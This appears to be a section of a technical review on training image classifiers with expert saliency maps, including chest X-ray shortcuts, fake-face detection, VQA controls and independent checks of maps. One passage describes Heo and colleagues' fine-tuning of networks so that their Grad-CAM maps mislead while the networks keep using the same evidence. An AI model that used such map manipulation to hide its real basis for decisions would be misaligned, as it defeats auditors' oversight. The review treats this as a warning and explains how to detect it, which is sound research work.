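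### Maps as warning signs at a new hospital

Saliency maps might still be useful after training if doctors could take a misplaced map as a sign that a prediction was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. Both were trained on NIH X-rays and then classified new images from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of 12 possible findings per X-ray.

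The researchers scored how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of saliency inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the saliency, the score is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

They then tried to detect wrong predictions using the network's confidence, with and without this map score. They measured the probability that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one. Adding the score improved this probability by a negligible amount at most at every site, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011.

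At the NIH, the convolutional network's findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the same level of confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Adding the map score to the error detector fitted at the NIH therefore made it perform worse in Hanoi (by 0.023). Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings and errors at each hospital, since the score performed close to chance for most individual findings.

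This experiment tested maps only as warning signs. Nobody corrected the maps or trained a network on them, so the results can't show whether doing so would help. They do suggest that a coarse correction would have little to fix. Between 47% and 64% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong, depending on the site, yet fewer than 3% had a map less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be. A penalty on attention outside the lungs and heart, like the one Tsuji and colleagues used, would hardly have affected these maps. Boxes around individual findings might do more, because the highest point of the network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 57.5% of findings at Stanford, compared with 88.8% for single points marked by other radiologists.

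Many of the new errors were also unrelated to which parts of the image the network used. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected 13.6% of enlarged hearts, compared with 40.9% at the NIH, but it still ranked patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. The threshold for reporting a finding was wrong for the new hospital. Adjusting it requires a sample of labelled local images but doesn't require maps.

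The average AUC fell by 0.033 at Stanford and rose by 0.064 in Hanoi, where a panel of five radiologists had provided cleaner labels. These changes are much smaller than the ones Viviano and colleagues created. Correcting maps can recover only the performance lost to shortcuts, and at some hospitals that loss may be very small.

### Fake faces from new generators

Human-drawn maps have also brought large gains on changed data outside medicine. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. The researchers showed pairs of faces to 363 people recruited online, who chose the real or the fake one and marked the areas that had helped them decide. The participants were right 69.2% of the time. The researchers kept only the markings from correct answers, which gave them 1,821 annotated training images.

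The map loss is the squared difference between the human map and the network's class activation map. Boyd and colleagues tested the network on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fake ones from six generators. Only five of the generators were new, because StyleGAN2 had also made some of the training faces, although they describe all six as absent from training.

In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues repeated the experiment with better settings and added two tasks. The first was detecting fake or altered irises, using markings from university students and staff. The second was detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays, using recordings of radiologists' gaze. Each result in the table is the average AUC over ten training runs.

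| Task and network | Without human maps | With human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, DenseNet | 0.528 | 0.714 |
| Faces, ResNet | 0.526 | 0.669 |
| Faces, Inception | 0.555 | 0.704 |
| Irises, DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Irises, ResNet | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| Irises, Inception | 0.877 | 0.917 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet | 0.733 | 0.755 |
| Chest X-rays, Inception | 0.737 | 0.753 |

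The gain was largest for faces, where most test images came from new generators. It was smaller for irises, where test images came from a competition, and smallest for chest X-rays, where training and test images came from the same collection. This pattern would be expected if human maps remove shortcuts. However, the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the ordinary face networks had much more room to improve because they were barely better than guessing.

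The face result is more convincing than ActDiff's gain on pneumonia in one important respect. Boyd and colleagues chose their settings using validation faces from the same generators as the training faces, so they didn't need examples from the new generators. They tried many more settings for the networks with human maps than for those without, but with a single setting for all three tasks, the maps still raised the AUC for faces by 0.07 to 0.09.

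Networks trained without human maps did not match those trained with them, even when given ten times as many faces from the original generators, presumably because the extra faces contained the same telltale flaws. For chest X-rays, ordinary training needed five to six times as many images to match training with human maps, so a hospital with plenty of labelled X-rays could get the same gain without eye tracking.

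It is less clear that the annotators' individual judgements mattered, since a plain blob in the centre of each image worked even better for faces. The annotators weren't experts in fake faces and never saw the network's maps or mistakes.

### Radiologists' gaze and outside hospitals

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, report that gaze can remove shortcuts in medical images. Their transformer divides each image into 196 patches and removes all but the 49 that received the most gaze. To preserve the wider context, it then adds the original patches back just before the last layer. A marker in the corner can therefore still reach that layer and act as a shortcut.

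On breast X-rays, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.8%. These percentages match 69 and 77 correct answers out of 83, a large gain on a small test. But an ordinary ResNet-50 without gaze data reached 91.6%, which is one fewer correct answer. On chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, while the AUC fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.741.

Ma and colleagues' tests do not fully support the claim in their paper's title. They split each dataset at random into training and test images, so a shortcut would have worked equally well on both. Their evidence that gaze removed shortcuts comes from inspecting Grad-CAM maps by eye. They judged that the maps had improved for 264 of the 410 images in the breast dataset, which include the images used for training.

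*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested gaze guidance on outside data. The researchers used eye-tracking recordings from five radiologists and three residents, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, they blacked out the parts of the X-ray the reader hadn't looked at. They trained networks on these images to grade the severity of lung disease. They then froze everything except the last part of each network and trained that part on a set of 2,897 ordinary X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, with some held out for validation and testing.

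On the Emory test images, four panels of three to eight readers raised the AUC by 4.1 to 5.9 percentage points, averaged over seven network designs with ten training runs each. Individual readers raised it by an average of 1.6 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested the networks on two outside collections without further training. On 6,334 COVID-19 X-rays, all four panels improved the AUC by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On 1,938 X-rays from the MIMIC-Eye collection, no panel made a significant difference, and training on a single reader's gaze lowered the AUC by an average of 1.4 points.

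This is the best evidence so far that clinicians' attention can improve a network's performance on X-rays from outside Emory. But the gains were smaller on those X-rays than on Emory's, and they should have been larger if gaze helps mainly by removing shortcuts. The comparison is rough, because the outside tests used two labels, normal and abnormal, instead of four grades.

Larger panels also supplied more training images. One reader provided about 700 blacked-out images and all eight provided 5,685, so Kittisut and colleagues can't separate the effect of more readers from that of more images. They also didn't train any of their 910 networks on images with randomly chosen parts blacked out. On the Emory images, the gain came from the convolutional networks. The plain vision transformer got worse on every measure, and the other transformer hardly changed.

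### Learning the regions without people

*ALIGN* avoids the cost of human maps by having a second network draw them. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, call this network the masker. For an image $x$ with the correct class $y$, it produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 and tries to bring the following difference close to 1:

$$d(x)=f_y(x\odot M)-f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big).$$

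Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when given only the part of the image inside the mask and 0.2 when given only the rest, the difference is 0.7. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier is trained to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and the two networks are trained alternately.

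Hong and colleagues trained the classifier on one source of photographs and tested it on others. They used four collections of everyday photographs and four sets of wildlife pictures, each set taken by cameras at a different location. None of the images were medical.

The ALIGN paper reports that its method consistently does better than others, but its full results are mixed. For everyday photographs, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of 12 combinations of training and test source, with an average gain of 1.3 percentage points. For wildlife, it was more accurate in 6 of 12, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Accuracy rose by 24 points in one of the wildlife combinations, but averaged over the other eleven, it fell by 1.5.

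Like Iwayoshi and colleagues' automatic editing, the masker has no knowledge beyond the labels and the classifier's own outputs, so it can favour shortcuts.

Hong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that good masks help under a distribution shift. They state that, for labels and outputs between −1 and 1, a network's mean squared error can differ between two sources by at most

$$4\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[f(x)]\,\big|,$$

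provided the labels are distributed in the same way. $\mathbb{E}_S$ and $\mathbb{E}_T$ are averages over the training and test sources.

A reversed shortcut, like the square beside the crosses, breaks this rule. Suppose half the labels are 1 and half are −1, and the network copies a shortcut that always equals the label in training and always has the opposite sign in the test. Its average output is 0 in both training and test, so under the formula the error cannot change. But the network gets every training answer right and every test answer wrong, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4.

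A network that ignores the background will do equally well on images from two sources that differ only in the background. But images from different hospitals also differ in how the lungs themselves look, which masks can't prevent.

### The missing test

None of these studies both had clinicians correct a network's misplaced maps on images it got wrong and tested the retrained network at an outside hospital. Kittisut and colleagues used clinicians and outside data, but they recorded where people looked while reading X-rays, not how they would correct a network. The residents in Rao and colleagues' study worked on X-rays that a network had misclassified, but the training and test images came from the same hospital. Shi and colleagues had doctors correct networks in a user study but did not report those networks' accuracy.

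Researchers could do part of this test with existing data. Faruqui and Dubey both trained and tested their networks on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. Chapagai and colleagues, who used VinDr-CXR as an outside source, matched 12 of its findings to the NIH labels and eight to Stanford's. Testing Faruqui and Dubey's networks, trained with and without the map loss, on the NIH and Stanford X-rays would show whether training on radiologists' boxes helps at another hospital. Testing real corrections would still require clinicians to review the network's mistakes.

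## Control experiments on whether the map's content matters

Training with clinicians' maps might improve a network's accuracy at an outside hospital for reasons other than the clinicians' knowledge. A map loss also makes it harder for a network to fit its training labels too closely. This effect, called regularisation, can raise accuracy whatever the maps show. Comparing the network with a copy that gets the same extra training without a map loss can't rule this out, because the copy doesn't get the regularisation. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the map loss and replacing the expert's maps with wrong ones.

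Each kind of wrong map removes a different part of the expert's information.

| Wrong map | What it keeps | What it means if the expert's maps do better |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | Only the extra loss | The content of the maps matters |
| Another image's map | The usual size and position of the region | Details of the individual image matter |
| The expert's map inverted | The outline of the region | Marking the region is better than marking everything else |

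*Teaching with Commentaries* (2020) describes random and shuffled controls for masks that a network produced for small photographs. The random masks were the same size as the real ones but were centred at random.

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 80% without a map loss, 84% with random maps, 85% with the expert's maps shuffled between patients, and 86% with the expert's maps correctly matched. Only one of the six points gained with the correctly matched maps depends on having the right map for each patient. Researchers also need to tune the weight of the map loss separately for each kind of map, or the settings may favour the expert's.

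Some studies outside medicine had similar controls. In Knights's study, shuffled maps produced about half of the gain in human-like attention. In Boyd and colleagues' work on fake faces, a plain central blob worked better than people's markings.

### Random cues in visual question answering

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the test on visual question answering (VQA), in which a network answers a question about a photograph. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. If dogs are usually white in the training answers and black in the test answers, a network that ignores the photograph will do badly.

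A standard network was fine-tuned with two published methods, HINT and SCR. Both use gradients to measure how strongly each region of the photograph affects the probability of an answer. HINT penalises the network if ranking the regions by influence gives a different order from people's ranking by importance. SCR penalises it if an irrelevant region affects the correct answer more than a relevant one does.

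Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training with random cues and with inverted cues, where each region's value was one minus its human importance. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is a similar dataset in which the common answers stay the same.

| Cues | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
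| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new in each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, the cues raised accuracy by eight or nine points whether they were right, wrong or random. The human cues improved the networks' grounding, meaning how often a correct answer depended most on a relevant region, but this improvement didn't make the networks more accurate. Even with the human cues, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on a relevant region.

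Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. The extra loss disrupted the network's tendency to answer from the question alone, which helped when the common answers changed between training and test but hurt when they didn't. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training questions also fell, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%.

To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty for giving any answer a high score. If the network gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its loss on that answer becomes

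$$-\log p-\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.5$. The network therefore can't become confident even when it is right. This penalty contains no information about the photograph, yet applying it to 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The result doesn't carry over directly to medical images. The shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the wording of the questions, so any loss that disrupts it can help. An X-ray classifier has no question to rely on, and the location of its evidence may matter more. But the experiment shows that a map loss can produce a nine-point gain even when the maps contribute nothing.

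### When correct cues help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, designed a method that does depend on correct cues. VisFIS combines the ordinary loss with four others, which train the network to:

- answer correctly when it receives only the relevant objects
- be uncertain when it receives only the irrelevant ones
- have low sensitivity to irrelevant objects
- match its saliency scores to the cues.

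The table shows accuracy on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training. One of the compared methods hides objects at random during training and needs no cues.

| Dataset | Labels only | Objects hidden at random | VisFIS, random cues | VisFIS, correct cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-drawn scenes) | 36.80 | 39.08 | 33.28 | 43.78 |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.80 | 31.65 | 29.93 | 34.88 |
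| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.76 | 29.34 | 27.51 | 31.21 |

Correct cues improved accuracy on all three datasets, and random cues reduced it. Regularisation alone therefore can't explain the gain. But the 10.5-point gap between correct and random cues on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the annotations, because random cues do harm. They train the network to answer from objects that may be irrelevant to the question, and to be uncertain when it receives the relevant one. The 4.7-point gain of correct cues over hiding objects at random is a better estimate of the annotations' value.

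The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, where a computer generated exact outlines of the relevant objects, and smallest on VQA-HAT, where the cues came from people uncovering parts of a blurred photograph with a mouse. A doctor's rough outline is probably more like the VQA-HAT cues.

The most accurate network did not have the most human-like maps. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the network's saliency scores and the cues was 0.29 after training on labels alone and 0.23 after training with VisFIS. Training only to match the cues raised it to 0.37, but accuracy was 41.61%, about two points lower than with VisFIS.

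Ying and colleagues found a clearer link between plausibility and accuracy by measuring a map's plausibility, or how well it agrees with the cues, separately from its faithfulness, or how well it identifies the objects the network used. They judged faithfulness by keeping or removing the highest-scoring objects and recording how the network's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, about 90% of predictions with the most plausible maps were right, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible. For unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a map should be both plausible and faithful before anyone takes it as a sign of a correct prediction.

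Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, identified another condition, which is that the network's input must contain the information needed for the answer. The networks they studied receive a list of objects from an object detector, which often misses or misnames them. Only 30% of the training questions in their GQA experiments came with all the information needed. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a horse, training the network to rely on that object teaches it the wrong thing.

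They added the missing information to the training input and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything necessary. When the common answers differed between training and testing, VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%. When they trained on the detector's original output, it raised accuracy from 55.9% to 57.6%.

Reich and Schultz also compared precise cues with cues based only on an object's position. More than half of the position-based cues marked irrelevant objects. With these imprecise cues, VisFIS reached 66.4% and kept about three-fifths of its gain. HINT and SCR lost less than one percentage point, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that cue content hardly affects those two methods.

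A correct outline of a lesion helps a medical classifier only if the network's features represent the lesion. This limit also applies when researchers freeze the feature extractor.

### Medical gains without a wrong-map comparison

*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 73% on chest X-rays for networks trained with expert regions, and at most 56.21% for those trained without them. The paper concludes that expert guidance is critical. That may be true, but comparing guided and unguided networks can't separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from the effect of an extra loss. Training with the regions shuffled between patients would test this without new annotations.

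Kittisut and colleagues compared networks guided by radiologists' gaze with one that had no gaze data, but they also trained the networks differently. The comparison network's main layers had learned only from everyday photographs, and the researchers trained just its last part on X-rays. For the gaze-guided networks, they first updated all the layers on partly blacked-out X-rays. Using gaze data from panels of readers raised F1 by 5.33 to 7.47 percentage points, but the researchers acknowledge that this gain could come partly from adapting those layers to X-rays.

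That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since networks trained on one reader's gaze also updated all their layers and gained only 1.87 points on average, which was not significant. But those networks had far fewer images, and the study had no control that blacked out random areas. To match one reader's gaze without AI help, that control would need to leave about a fifth of each X-ray visible.

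Hong and colleagues ran an experiment similar to a wrong-map control on everyday photographs. They trained some networks to match their Grad-CAM maps to outlines from a general segmentation model, and others to match their maps to each pixel's brightness, which has no particular connection with the class.

| Photograph collection | No map loss | Segmentation outlines | Brightness | ALIGN's learned masks |
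|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |

Brightness maps gave higher accuracy than the outlines on all four collections, and on VOC2007 their accuracy was almost the same as that of ALIGN's learned masks. Hong and colleagues write that both kinds of fixed map improved on training without a map loss, but in these results the brightness maps did so on only one collection and the outlines on none. A researcher who tested only the learned masks on VOC2007 could have credited them with a gain that brightness maps also produce.

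### How a map can change while the reasons stay the same

A network's Grad-CAM map can change while all its outputs stay the same. Suppose a network with global average pooling adds up the evidence for pneumonia from the lung and from a corner of the image that may contain a hospital's marker. If the marker contributes 6 and the lung 1, the map highlights the corner.

Training with a map loss now adds two features that respond equally on every X-ray. One adds 5 to the evidence in the lung and the other subtracts 5 from the evidence in the corner. The total stays the same, but the map highlights the lung.

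| Network | Marker | Corner | Lung | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the map loss | Present | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Before the map loss | Removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the map loss | Present | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| After the map loss | Removed | −5 | 6 | 1 |

Removing the marker lowers the score by 6 in both networks, so they rely on it equally. The map loss has changed only where the map places the evidence.

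In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with a loss that rewarded misleading maps. In one version, the maps were meant to highlight a frame around the edge of every photograph, wherever the object was. Grad-CAM maps met the researchers' criterion for a successful manipulation on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation photographs. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5% for VGG19, from 76.1% to 74.2% for ResNet50 and from 74.4% to 73.7% for DenseNet121.

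In another version, the researchers swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked on most test pictures for ResNet50, whose ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. It hardly worked for DenseNet121, so some networks' maps are harder to change than others.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a DenseNet121 trained to suppress the most highlighted areas of its map had also changed which parts of the image it used. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map and recorded how the output changed. When they followed the original network's map, the outputs of the original and manipulated networks changed almost identically. The manipulated network's map was a worse guide than a random order. The manipulated network was apparently still using the old regions while its map highlighted others.

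Heo and colleagues wanted to warn regulators that a developer could hide a model's bias in this way. A developer who trains on an expert's map isn't trying to hide bias, but the training objective rewards a better map whether or not the model's reasons for its predictions improve.

### Checks that don't reuse the training map

Scoring a network with the same saliency method that it trained on is circular, because the training may have changed only what that method measures. Testing on new images shows that the change in the maps carries over to other patients, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Heo and colleagues' misleading maps also carried over to new photographs. Faruqui and Dubey say that their Grad-CAM scores can't establish whether other saliency methods would agree.

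After one of their networks was trained with the map loss, its heat map for an enlarged heart spread onto the blank border that the software had added to make the X-ray square. The border contains no part of the heart, so the heat there can't mark the anatomy behind the prediction.

The easiest independent check is to use a different saliency method, but it can miss the manipulation. Heo and colleagues trained Grad-CAM maps to highlight the frame. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network, shifted to the frame on fewer than 6% of photographs and would have exposed the manipulation. But in DenseNet121, a simple gradient map met the criterion for successful manipulation on 92% of photographs, so it would have shown the same misleading frame. Many saliency methods depend on gradients, so one penalty can affect several of them.

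Altering the image is a more direct check. A deletion test removes the most highlighted pixels first and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. An insertion test starts with an uninformative image and restores those pixels first. The results should be compared with the effect of removing equally large areas elsewhere, since a large black patch can disturb a network wherever it is.

Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, used both tests on a network that finds four kinds of retinal lesion. The network computes a separate attention map for each kind and uses it in its prediction. When they trained the network without the map loss, its attention moved to regions outside the lesions, but those regions still raised the prediction, so the maps still identified evidence the network was using.

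Detection was only slightly worse without the map loss. The network had apparently learned to use other evidence that worked almost as well on these images, such as signs that often accompany a lesion. Relying on that evidence would be a problem in practice if it doesn't accompany the lesion in other patients.

Passing such checks doesn't guarantee good performance on changed data. Ying and colleagues measured how accurately their networks answered from relevant objects alone, how uncertain the answers were with only irrelevant objects, and how little the answers changed when irrelevant objects were added. Ordinary test accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on changed data. Adding the three measures to the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.852, so they didn't help identify which networks would perform well on changed data.

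### The right place and the wrong feature

Even a faithful map shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. A network may use the right lung on an X-ray because of a cloudy area that indicates pneumonia, or because of fine grain that one hospital's scanner leaves across the image. The heat map looks the same in both cases.

Suppose a network reports pneumonia when its score is above 2.5. Cloudiness in the right lung adds 2 to the score, and scanner grain there adds 3. Only hospital A's scanner produces this grain, and most of hospital A's patients in the training data had pneumonia.

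| Patient | Cloudiness | Grain | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 2 | 3 | 5 | Pneumonia |
| Hospital A, healthy | 0 | 3 | 3 | Pneumonia |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 2 | 0 | 2 | Healthy |
| Hospital B, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | Healthy |

The network is wrong about two of the four patients, and in each case it depends entirely on the hospital. Yet all its evidence comes from the right lung, so a map loss that penalises heat outside the lung would be zero. A deletion test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because covering the lung removes both the cloudiness and the grain.

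The useful test is to change the feature and leave the region alone. Smoothing away the grain on the first patient's X-ray would reduce the score from 5 to 2 and change the output to "healthy", even though the signs of pneumonia would still be there. Someone must already suspect the grain to run this test. Viviano and colleagues similarly conclude from their X-ray experiments that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined".

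### What attention maps and input gradients can guarantee

These objections apply less strongly to an ABN. An ABN that uses $g\cdot M$ can't keep relying on the features in a cell where the map is zero, whereas an ordinary network can keep relying on features that its Grad-CAM map doesn't highlight.

But a map that affects the prediction can also carry information in its shape. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) demonstrates this with pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with four solid rectangles added. A network learned to mask the picture and classify what remained visible. The masks often revealed rectangles and avoided the digit, so the choice of rectangles encoded the answer. Accuracy was about 99%. Uncovering random patches as well disrupted this code, and accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Uncovering random patches during training made the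 masks concentrate on the digits.

An ABN could learn a similar code because its attention branch processes the whole image before it produces the map. Training on an expert's maps limits the codes the branch can learn, but if the maps for healthy eyes are blank, a blank map indicates that the eye is healthy. The branch could then use a shortcut to decide whether to leave the map blank.

A penalty on input gradients offers a different kind of guarantee. Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ only outside the expert region, and the gradient for the pixels outside it has a length of at most $\varepsilon$ at every point on the straight line between the two images. Then the network's output $f$ satisfies

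$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 .$$

If a marker of 20 by 20 pixels changes from black (0) to white (1), the distance between the images is $\sqrt{400}=20$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output can change by at most 0.2. A small gradient limits how much the marker can affect the output, which a better Grad-CAM map does not. However, training reduces the gradient only at the training images, and nothing ensures that it stays small between an image with the marker and one without it.

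In Ying and colleagues' experiments, penalising gradients for irrelevant objects raised accuracy on the changed CLEVR-XAI questions from 36.80% to 38.88%. Hiding objects at random, which needs no annotations, raised it to 39.08%.
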